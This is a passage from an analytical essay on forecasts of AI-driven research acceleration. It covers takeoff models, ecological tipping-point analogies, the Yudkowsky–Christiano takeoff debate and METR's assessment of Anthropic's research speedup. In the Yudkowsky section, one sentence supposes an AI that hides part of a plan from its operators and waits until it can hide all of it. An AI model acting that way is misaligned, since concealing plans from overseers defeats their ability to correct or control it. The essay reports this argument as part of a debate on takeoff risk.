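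The third method extrapolates revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates, and he became somewhat more confident. But the agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because the same people guessed the inputs for all three methods and the methods share one model of how research speeds up. The forecasters tried not to look at the results before choosing their inputs, but Lifland had already seen the output of a simplified uplift model. Revenue may also already be growing more slowly than they assumed. They assumed that the leading company's revenue was growing five- to sevenfold a year, while Anthropic's 47% growth in the third quarter of 2026 would come to 4.7-fold over a year.

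### Feedback across research sectors

Most of these models focus on one field of research, or on research and investment together. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network of sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

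The connections between sectors matter for the same reason as in Jones's economy of ideas and capital. Suppose a 1% gain in software leads, one turn later, to a further 0.8% gain in software and a 0.5% gain in chips, while a 1% gain in chips leads to a 0.5% gain in software and a 0.2% gain in chips. In either sector alone, gains would shrink toward zero, because each would be smaller than the one before. With the two connected, an initial 1% gain in software leads to software gains of 0.8%, 0.89%, 0.96% and 1.04% over the next four turns, and the gains keep growing after that.

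In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues fully automated software research and automated just 5% of research elsewhere. Growth reached a singularity within six years. They find that essential tasks AI can't yet do don't prevent this, as long as AI takes them over fast enough. But how fast AI will take over those tasks is one of the main things in dispute.

The result is best read as showing that modest automation outside software can determine whether an acceleration continues, not as predicting a date. In an earlier qualitative analysis that drew on Halperin and Houlden's mathematics, Forethought put the chance that a loop could sustain an acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Ord's point about generation time applies here too, because the loops most likely to keep accelerating are also the slowest.

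### How the models compare

| Model | What feeds back | What starts the acceleration | What ends it | What can fall | Headline forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | AI research on software and hardware | AI does a growing share of research tasks | Not designed to forecast this | Nothing in its forecast | Human-level AI in 2040, or about 2030 with newer data |
| GATE | Output, investment and research | Automation raises output | Physical limits and the rising cost of compute | The stock of chips, if the planner invests less | Human-level AI in 2034 |
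| Forethought | AI labour and software | Full automation of AI research | Returns fall to zero at a ceiling | Only the growth rate | 57% chance of 3 years' progress in one |
| AI Futures Project | Coding, research taste and compute | Automated coding | Limits of intelligence, or a shortage of compute | Only the growth rate, unless a user cuts compute | Automated Coder in mid-2028 or mid-2030 (first update of 2026) |
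| Davidson and colleagues | Research sectors and output | Full automation of software research and 5% elsewhere | Nothing before the singularity | Nothing in the reported simulation | Singularity within six years |

None of these forecasts contains a crash, but that is very weak evidence against one, because their rules for software progress can't produce it. Suppose an investment bust removed 90% of the compute in Davidson and Houlden's model. With a tenth as many AI researchers and a tenth as much compute for experiments, research would run at about a quarter of its former speed, but software would keep improving. People could run only a tenth as much AI as before, which would be a severe crash in practice, but the model's main curve would show only slower growth.

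The AI Futures Model comes closer to allowing for a setback. Its compute and human labour grow more slowly in later years, to reflect limits on chips, energy and investment. The forecasters can now also use it to study policies that reduce the compute available for AI development, but a user has to enter that reduction. The model has no mechanism by which disappointed investors could cause one. Since mid-2026 its forecasts have also been conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, which rules out a slowdown by governments.

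Forecasting models also smooth over new research paradigms. Suppose that routine improvements double software efficiency every year, and that every five years a new design adds an eightfold gain. Over five years efficiency rises 256-fold, the same as a smooth doubling every seven and a half months. A forecaster who extends that smooth trend is right on average. But if the new designs stop coming, growth drops to one doubling a year, and if AI can find one every year, efficiency rises 16-fold a year. Davidson and Houlden accept this criticism. Their model follows smooth trends, so they expect it to underestimate the chances of both a radical breakthrough and a paradigm that stops yielding progress soon after AI takes over the research. Kokotajlo has wondered whether to give new paradigms a certain chance each year of changing the slope of the trend.

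The modellers have reasonable grounds for assuming smooth progress. Nobody knows how to estimate the date or size of a breakthrough, and an invented number could make a forecast look more precise without making it better. The AI Futures Project also thinks that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone, and that an explicit model at least lets critics see which assumption they reject. These are good reasons to use the models for the early part of an acceleration, where the trends are recent and the main inputs can be checked within a year or two. They give little support for using the models to forecast the ending, because it lies beyond all the data and, in most of these models, the modellers had to choose it.

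## What counts as a qualitative change, and whether AI has had one

The collapse argument depends on qualitative changes, which the forecasting models mostly smooth out. People use terms like "phase change" for at least four processes: crossing a threshold, flipping between stable states, going through a cycle of breakdown and renewal, and changing the rule of growth. Only the last is certain to be the kind of change the collapse argument depends on.

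### Crossing a threshold under a fixed rule

In a nuclear pile, an early type of reactor, each neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The reaction dies out if every 1,000 neutrons lead to 999 in the next generation, and grows if they lead to 1,001. Starting from 1,000 neutrons, the shrinking reaction has on average less than one left after 10,000 generations, while the growing one has about 22 million. The physics is the same in both cases, and a little extra uranium is enough to turn the shrinking reaction into the growing one.

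The returns to research, r, could cross a similar threshold at 1, but the effect would be milder. A reaction just below its threshold dies out, whereas software with r just below 1 keeps improving, but at a declining rate. To show that AI had crossed this threshold, researchers would need a single equation that fits the data on both sides of it, with r rising gradually from below 1 to above it.

### Shifts between stable states

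With the same supply of nutrients, a shallow lake can be clear and full of plants or murky and full of algae. Each state maintains itself, as Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001) explain in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*. In clear water, plants hold down the sediment and shelter the water fleas that eat algae. In murky water, few plants survive, so fish eat the water fleas and stir up mud as they search for food. Nutrient pollution often has little visible effect on a clear lake until it passes a critical level, when the lake abruptly turns murky.

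Their simplest model, with some letters changed to avoid confusion, is

dx/dt = a − bx + c × x^n/(x^n + h^n)

Here x is murkiness, a is the inflow of nutrients and b is the rate at which the lake loses them. The last term is the recycling of nutrients within the lake, which increases steeply once x gets close to h. The table shows where the lake settles if b, c and h are all 1 and n is 8.

| Nutrient inflow | Murkiness while inflow is rising | Murkiness while inflow is falling |
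|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 1.57 |
| 0.7 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

This lake turns murky when the inflow passes 0.66, but it doesn't clear until the inflow drops below 0.39. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands lost most of its underwater plants around 1970 as phosphorus built up. They returned in the 1990s, after phosphorus had fallen well below the level at which they had disappeared. Removing most of the fish sometimes restores a lake sooner.

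Neither a sudden change nor a positive feedback loop proves that a system has two stable states. A system with only one can also respond steeply, and the feedback may be too weak to create a second. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, list five signs to look for together: an abrupt shift, positive feedback, a gradual change in conditions beforehand, measurements that cluster around two or more levels, and hysteresis. They examined algae and tiny animals separately in nine lakes. Only four of the 18 records seemed to show a shift between stable states, although several others showed abrupt changes.

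In AI, hysteresis is most likely to occur in investment. Lenders who lost money on data centres might not resume lending even after interest rates returned to their earlier level. AI capability also depends on history, but in a more favourable way. If the world's compute fell to its 2023 level, developers could still build better models than they did then, because they would keep the methods discovered since.

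### The adaptive cycle

The ecologist C. S. Holling treated breakdown as a normal part of an ecosystem's development. In his adaptive cycle, fast-spreading plants first colonise open ground. Slower-growing trees then take over and lock up most of the nutrients, which makes the forest efficient but less able to absorb a shock. Eventually a fire or an insect outbreak releases the nutrients. During the reorganisation that follows, new species can take hold, so the next forest may differ from the old one.

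AI development has some of the same features. Companies have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres designed for current methods, which makes it harder to change course. A bust would release chips and researchers, some of whom might try ideas that the boom had crowded out. But this kind of renewal comes after a breakdown, while in the model of cities a reset comes in time to prevent a collapse.

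To show that AI had gone through an adaptive cycle, researchers would have to measure a loss of flexibility before the bust and then trace the resources the bust freed into something new. Without this evidence, they could fit almost any boom and bust to the four phases in hindsight. Holling and his colleagues often described the cycle as a metaphor, and it is more useful for raising questions than for making predictions.

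### A change in the rule of growth

A new input or method can change the constants in the growth rule, or the rule itself, as farming and industry did in Hanson's account of economic history. The best evidence of such a change in AI comes from comparing results with and without the new method at equal compute. Showing that the change was also a reset is much harder, because nobody observes how the old method would have done if everyone had kept using it.

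### Early-warning signals and their record

A system close to a shift between stable states often recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which ecologists call critical slowing down. In the model lake, most of this slowing happens near the tipping point. A small disturbance shrinks by half in 0.7 units of time when the nutrient inflow is 0.3, in 1.0 units at an inflow of 0.6, and in 2.0 units at 0.65, just below the tipping point.

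Slow recovery also makes successive ordinary measurements more alike, which statisticians call rising autocorrelation, and makes them fluctuate more. If random disturbances stayed the same size, the variance of the model lake's murkiness would nearly triple as the inflow rose from 0.3 to 0.65.

Researchers have seen these signals in real ecosystems. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) describes an experiment in which ecologists gradually added predatory fish to a Wisconsin lake. Both signals rose before the lake's food web changed. In the Baltic Sea, the signals rose three to five years before a major change in the late 1980s. The Baltic study used only data from before a date chosen in advance, but the researchers already knew what had happened next.

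The warning signals look less reliable when researchers also include systems that did not tip. In a study of 230 fish stocks, the signals appeared before about half of the collapses, and about 40% of the stocks that showed them did not collapse. Fishing can cause false alarms because it makes fish numbers fluctuate more. In the nine lakes studied by O'Brien and colleagues, the best method was right about 59% of the time with monthly data and 71% with yearly data, which is not clearly better than chance in so small a sample. One version of a machine-learning model detected about 90% of the true shifts but gave false alarms in at least 80% of the other cases.

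*Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* by Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024) reviews 20 years of research and is more favourable, finding that the signals worked in most case studies. Selection probably explains much of the difference, because researchers have usually tested the signals on systems they already knew had tipped. For example, fluctuations in Atlantic cod increased before the stock collapsed in the early 1990s, but a later analysis couldn't distinguish this increase from chance.

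### Why the signals may fail for AI

The standard signals depend on a system having a stable state to return to, which a growing system lacks. On the growth curve with p = 2 that starts at 1 and reaches infinity after 8 years, a lucky discovery that puts A 10% ahead at the start will leave it 22% ahead after four years and 57% ahead after six. With exponential growth, A would stay 10% ahead. Disturbances therefore last or grow even when the rule of growth is not about to change, so an analyst who looked for lasting effects and growing fluctuations would find them all the time.

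One way around this is to study the growth rate, which might have a steady value to return to. But Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend at least 30 to 50 observations for each estimate of variance or autocorrelation, and revealing a trend takes a series of estimates. Leading AI models don't appear often enough to provide that much data before conditions change.

Some systems can also respond faster before an abrupt change, instead of more slowly. In *Critical speed-up vs critical slow-down*, Pomeau and Le Berre (2011) analysed a block that sticks and then suddenly slips as a spring pulls it across a surface. The slow phase ends because its equation has a finite-time singularity, and the block responds faster to noise before it slips. This result casts doubt on using slower recovery as a warning that hyperbolic growth is about to end. Titus and Gelbaum (2019) found the same effect with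 a different cause in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*. If the range of conditions from which a population can recover narrows, and the pull back towards equilibrium strengthens, fluctuations and autocorrelation fall before the shift.

Fast changes and shocks cause further problems for the method. Coral reefs often change state after a single heatwave or storm, which gives the signals no time to build up. A ban on chip exports could change AI just as suddenly. Reviewers disagree about whether the signals appear when conditions change too fast for a system to keep up. Dakos and colleagues think they could, while Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes expect none. The method may suit the markets around AI better than AI capability itself. For instance, chip rental prices that took longer and longer to settle after each disruption could be a sign of growing fragility.

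### Did reinforcement learning rescue a slowing trend?

The best recent candidate for a reset in AI is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which became prominent in late 2024. Until then, companies had improved their models largely by pretraining ever larger ones on more data. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. With the newer method, a model tries mathematics or programming problems many times, a computer checks the results, and training makes the successful reasoning more likely. OpenAI's o1, released as a preview in September 2024, was the first well-known model trained this way.

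The method works. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that applying it to one of its pretrained models raised the model's score on a 2024 US mathematics competition from 16% to 71%. This is close to an ideal comparison, because the pretraining was the same before and after.

It is less clear that progress had been running out without it. The table gives some of METR's 2025 estimates of how long a task each model could complete half the time.

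| Model | Release | Task length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.5 hours |

From 2019 to early 2025, task length doubled about every seven months. At that pace it should have quadrupled in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it didn't even double. This supports a slowdown, though each estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The recovery began with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three months before the preview of o1. Anthropic has published too little about that model's training to rule out early use of methods similar to o1's. In a December 2025 analysis, Epoch AI found a speed-up at a similar date, with its capabilities index rising by about 8 points a year until around April 2024 and by about 15 a year since.

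Pretraining was also still improving models, but the new reasoning training was a much better way to improve at mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a much larger model released in February 2025 without that training, scored 37% on the same mathematics competition, up from 9% for GPT-4o. The smaller o3-mini, which had the training, scored 87%.

Others see the whole change as continuous. Developers had already used reinforcement learning to make chatbots more helpful and, long before that, to train programs to play games such as Go. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found that pretrained models could solve at least as many problems as their reinforcement-trained versions when given enough attempts. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64. On this view, the new training mainly made existing abilities reliable.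 That is still very useful, because a user often can't tell which of 64 answers is right.

Some of the faster growth may also be temporary, as Kokotajlo suspected. Suppose reinforcement learning starts with 1% as much compute as pretraining, and its compute grows tenfold every six months. After a year it uses as much as pretraining, and it can then keep growing at that pace only if total compute does too. The change in method was real and probably sped up progress. But the evidence that it prevented a plateau is weak, and nothing suggests that it prevented a crash.

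### From software to chips to factories

The AI development loop could also gain new inputs as it widens from software to chip technology and then chip production, the order in which Forethought expects AI to automate them. Software research needs no physical work, and AI companies can collect the data needed to automate their own jobs. Chip research involves more varied tasks, physical experiments and knowledge that specialists pass on through apprenticeship. Chip production also needs advanced robots in mines and factories.

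The loops add to one another, and the table gives Forethought's very rough estimates of what each contributes. "Room for improvement" means how much each loop could multiply effective compute before approaching physical limits.

| Loop added | Main delay | Room for improvement | Chance that all loops so far accelerate progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a model: months | A trillionfold | 50% |
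| Chip technology | Adapting factories and making new chips: many months | A further millionfold | 75% |
| Chip production | Building factories: years | A further 100,000-fold on Earth | 90% |

The trillionfold figure for software is especially uncertain. It depends on the assumptions that the first AI to match top human experts will need 100,000 times as much computation to train as a person uses to learn, and that software could then become another 10 million times more efficient. In their later Forethought model, Davidson and Houlden put the first factor at only 10,000. For chips, current technology might allow a hundredfold improvement. Reaching the full millionfold improvement would mean approaching the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. Chip production could grow a further billionfold if people captured all of the sun's energy in space.

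At the recent pace of tenfold growth a year, these limits allow about 12 years of progress from software, 6 from chip technology and 5 from chip production on Earth.

If a shortage of compute stopped a software explosion, the chip loops could act as resets, because they would ease that shortage. They would help much less if the limit were reliable data or decisions that only people can make. Chip companies can also automate their research while software is still improving, so the loops may overlap rather than each starting only when the previous one stalls.

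In the model of cities, resets have to come faster and faster, but in AI development they would naturally come further apart, because the delays grow from months to years. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a software explosion slows after improving effective compute about a thousandfold, and the chip loops start slowly before becoming very fast. A long pause between the two need not reduce AI capability, but it could cause an investment bust if companies had borrowed expecting rapid progress to continue.

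But later resets won't necessarily be slower. In another scenario, software improves effective compute at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to build and equip chip factories much faster. The next loops then take over before anyone notices a slowdown. Forethought thinks effective compute could conceivably double every day or so, about 100 times as fast as in recent years. It points out that fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in days. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and factories might never reproduce that quickly. In a third scenario, neither software nor chip technology is enough, and progress accelerates only once AI and robots also build the factories.

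### Thresholds or continuity?

The chip loops would extend a process people already understand. A new approach to AI is something someone has to discover, and it might quickly make AI far more capable. In 2021 two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, debated whether to expect such a jump. Yudkowsky was responding to Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which argues that AI will transform the economy gradually before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful.

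Yudkowsky's main example is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains have similar parts, but only humans build nuclear plants and spaceships. Evolution never selected for those skills, so a fairly small change in design must have opened up many kinds of work at once. He concludes that AI developers could come across a similar change. He also thinks a system with 95% of the necessary ideas may have far less than 10% of the effect. For instance, an AI that could hide only 95% of a plan from its operators would have reason to wait until it could hide all of it.

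*Takeoff Speeds* replies that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas companies are trying to make AI useful, so they should find useful systems earlier in development. Yudkowsky objects that this explains why the human case might not apply to AI, but gives no positive reason to expect smooth progress.

Christiano expected AI to overtake human researchers when it contributes about as much to progress as they do, not when it is already a thousand times faster. Suppose human researchers contribute 1 unit of progress a year, while AI contributes 0.1 and doubles its contribution every year. Total annual progress over six years is then 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.8, 2.6 and 4.2 units. Progress speeds up a great deal, but no single year comes as a shock. Christiano expected AI's impact to take about a year, not weeks, to double once it had overtaken human researchers.

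He attributes jumps like AlphaGo's, the program that beat the world's best Go players, to a large company entering a field where few people had spent much. Such jumps should become rarer once companies have spent trillions of dollars on AI. But he accepts that a sudden takeoff could happen if people refused to use AI for research and then changed their minds.

Events since 2021 have been closer to Christiano's account. Coding assistants started weak and became steadily more useful, and investment has grown enormously. Yudkowsky doubted that AI would attract trillions of dollars before the end, because he expected regulation to block most of the profits. But his central claim is about what happens after AI crosses a threshold, so these developments don't refute it.

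*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that METR's trend looks smooth. It argues that the last missing piece, perhaps long-term memory or the ability to keep learning, could still make AI suddenly far more capable. It also says that nobody knows where the thresholds are. Smooth progress up to any date is compatible with a jump the day after, so the claim is difficult to test, and a smooth trend doesn't prove that no jump will come.

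The comparison with a nuclear pile leaves out generation time. At a multiplication factor of 1.001, a reaction takes about 700 generations to double. Those pass quickly in a pile, but if each generation took three months, like training a leading model, doubling would take more than 170 years. For AI to take off abruptly, each round of self-improvement would have to achieve much more than the minimum needed to sustain growth, or take much less time. Yudkowsky thinks both are possible, because an AI could examine its own code, test changes on copies of itself and run on far more chips. The minimum time for a useful round is therefore central to the dispute.

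### Whether current methods need replacing

Some prominent researchers think AI needs a new approach to match or surpass general human ability. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that language models don't understand the physical world well enough. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects that they don't keep learning from their own experience. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in November 2025 that models generalise much worse than people and that AI was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce human-level general intelligence.

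AI has improved a great deal since then, and METR's trend continued at its fast pace into 2026. But what counts as a "current approach" has also changed. Large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems would have been a new approach in 2023 and was standard by 2025. The critics could therefore be right that today's methods are not enough, while progress continues because developers keep changing them.

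If AI does need something fundamentally new, people may still have to supply the idea. AI agents fell far short of human researchers when Owen and Bye asked them to invent a training technique. Putting an idea to use also takes time. The design behind modern chatbots dates from 2017 but matured only in 2022, as *If Anyone Builds It* notes. Those five years went largely to engineering and experiments, which AI agents could probably do faster, though tests at the largest scale would still need a lot of compute. It is much less certain that AI agents could speed up the original discovery.

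## Measurements of AI's effect on AI research

AI has already sped up much of AI research, whether or not it can find the field's next big idea. The best evidence of how much comes from Anthropic, which opened many of its internal records to the evaluation nonprofit METR in August 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

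METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, with a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores (including those of unreleased models), training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

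Anthropic's main published measure was its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The company compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
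| The index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The index covers only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on many of its benchmarks.

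METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI helped in late 2025, when the acceleration began. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. So far the speedup has mostly come from people working with AI.

The assessment also bears on the collapse argument, which depends on some input running short. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no strongly diminishing returns either. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the bottleneck finding, which matters most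 to the collapse argument.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

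Accounts differ on Anthropic's role in starting the assessment. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, says that Anthropic commissioned it. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic invited METR, which is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work. Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

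Anthropic had an incentive to report fast progress because it was about to sell shares, but METR went further than the company had on whether AI had doubled the speed of its research. Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that the private version of that report put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

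Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling caused by AI, though the difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The result therefore doesn't seem to reflect METR's expectations. But the public evidence for a doubling is one index at one company over one year, and the rest of the case depends on trusting METR's judgement.

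### Why doubled progress requires much faster research

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, because their work is only one of the inputs. A worked example needs three assumptions:

1. Better software and more training compute each supplied half of the earlier progress, and training compute is still growing at its old rate.
2. The pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.5 × compute^0.5, where labour is research labour and compute is the computing power for experiments.
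3. Compute for experiments is also growing at its old rate.

For overall progress to double, software has to improve three times as fast, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. With no extra compute for experiments, that takes nine times as much labour, because the square root of 9 is 3. If AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, it had to make software improve 2.6 times as fast, which takes 6.8 times as much labour.

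Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, uses similar reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) to estimate a range of 4 to 9. She then raises the estimate to about 10, because faster research also uses up the easier ideas faster. She compares a value of 10 to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. She considers this worth more than having ten times as many researchers, because a larger group would get in one another's way.

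The third assumption is the weakest. When AI makes it easy to think up and code experiments, a company has good reason to run more of them. In the example, if compute for experiments had tripled relative to its old trend, labour would also have needed only to triple.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that something like this happened. Its model, taken from Greenblatt, makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect. Multiplying METR's 80% by this share gives AI 44% of the credit. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't address this, because the compute that trains the final model is separate from the compute used for experiments.

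Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, but the company may not have been able to expand its experiments that much without taking chips away from customers. METR did not verify how Anthropic divides its compute. Dividing the credit between AI and extra compute is also partly a matter of accounting, because it would be reasonable to credit AI with the results of the extra experiments if they were worthwhile only because AI could design and run them.

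This dispute bears on whether a shortage of compute would stop the loop. If AI labour tripled the pace of software progress without unusual growth in experiments, labour would be a fairly good substitute for experiments, contrary to the lower of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, and a shortage would be less likely to stop the loop. If labour and experiments grew together, the acceleration is little evidence of what would happen without more chips, and limits on research compute would be a more effective way to slow AI development, as Tadepalli suggests.

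### Code, surveys and finished work

Measures of what researchers do are mixed. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged a steady amount of code per day from 2021 to 2024, but eight times the 2024 amount in the second quarter of 2026. The amount began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked on their own for longer. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

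Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to convert the figure into a speedup of research. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that the value of their work is proportional to code^0.5 × other work^0.5. Eight times the code, with no change in the other work, would make a researcher 2.8 times as productive. Under Greenblatt's formula, progress would be 1.77 times as fast.

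Kwa found that the productivity gain stays between about 2.7 and 3.1 across a wide range of assumptions about how well code can substitute for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers must have moved much of their time out of coding, so they get more of everything else done. If it is a good substitute, they must have moved time into coding, and part of the eightfold rise comes from the extra hours.

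The estimated gain depends largely on what the code is worth. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for the same kind of task when they could use AI. Correcting for a factor of 1.8 and assuming that AI helps most with unimportant code reduces the estimated gain to about 2. People also write programs they would not have bothered with before, some of which do little for research. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree.

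Surveys are a poor check on estimates of AI speedup. Anthropic's staff put their own speedup at a factor of 4 in March and informally at about 12 by the autumn, which is close to Cotra's estimate. But when METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey by the company in May, it found that the results provided little evidence because of the small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. People are also bad at judging their own speedup. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The models were much weaker then, but people may well still misjudge their speedup.

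Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' activity far more than it raised software releases. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code and get the product ready for users. AI research has similar bottlenecks, so Anthropic's code figures can't establish that its models are improving faster. METR's index is better evidence on this point because it measures the finished models.

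### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Five weeks before METR published its assessment, the futurist Naam (2026) argued in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the feedback loop was far too weak to run away. By his reading of the data, it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He thinks impressive figures for AI's work translate into much less actual progress, and that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may be needed just to offset the growing difficulty of research. He still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology, and says he could be wrong, as forecasters have often underestimated AI.

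The argument about resources depends on the choice of axes, as Lambert's forecast of linear progress did. Epoch's index is roughly logarithmic, so each point takes more resources than the last and returns seem to diminish steeply. If a graph shows software efficiency instead, and doubling research input doubles efficiency, the same history looks like constant returns. Exponentially growing inputs therefore aren't enough to show that progress is approaching a limit.

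Naam's claim about the strength of the loop doesn't have this weakness, because it concerns how much research effort grows each time software efficiency doubles, which is the same however the graph is drawn.

The method of Cunningham and colleagues allows a comparison between the claim and METR's result. They assume that the loop sustains itself if every 4.5-point gain on the index doubles research effort. If Anthropic's models improved by 15 points a year from February to October 2025, in line with Epoch's trend, and 1.9 times as fast over the following year, they gained about 38 points in total. Research effort would have had to double more than eight times over that period for the loop to sustain itself. The table shows how far various labour speedups over the same period would fall short.

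| Speedup of research labour | Doublings of labour | How many times stronger the loop would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

Naam's range of 5 to 10 fits a speedup of about 1.8 to 3.2, which includes Kwa's estimate. Even Cotra's tenfold speedup would leave the loop too weak to sustain itself. So METR's finding undermines Naam's view that progress isn't accelerating, but is compatible with his view that the loop still depends on growing supplies of compute and people.

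This calculation could underestimate the loop. It averages over 20 months, and if most of the speedup came in the last few, each new point may now add much more than the average. Cunningham and colleagues saw signs of such a trend. Higher returns to research would also lower the threshold. But if experimental compute contributed as much to the acceleration as Tadepalli thinks, the labour speedup was probably nearer the top row than the bottom.

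### One speedup, continued acceleration or an approaching limit

The optimistic and alarmed readings of METR's assessment mostly differ on whether a doubled pace will hold, keep rising or fall back. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, expects that a twofold speedup may soon become fourfold and then eightfold, and notes that even a single doubling could bring superhuman AI as early as 2028 or 2029. Cotra calculates that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The data so far can't show whether the acceleration will compound.

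Mowshowitz points out that, from public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was unusually good and the underlying pace of progress never changed. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes this much less plausible, because they continue the steeper trend. This is evidence of a lasting rise in the pace, at least over a year, but not that the pace keeps rising.

Even another year of data might barely be enough if METR repeated its assessment in October 2027, measuring the new year as precisely as the last one and again comparing it with the pace before October 2025.

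| What happens to the pace | Estimate for the second year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| It returns to its old level | 1.0 | 0.8–1.5 |
| It stays at the new level | 1.9 | 1.5–2.8 |
| It rises by the same factor again | 3.6 | 2.8–5.3 |

The intervals only just separate. With a smaller change, they would overlap.

Epoch's capability trend is consistent with either a one-time speedup or a series of speedups. The index began rising faster in 2024 and then held a roughly steady pace for a year and a half, as it would after a one-time speedup. But a rise from 8 points a year to 15 and then to 28 also looks like the start of a series. The first increase coincided with new training methods and the second with AI assistance, so there is little reason to treat them as two steps of one process. The 28-point figure also describes only one company.

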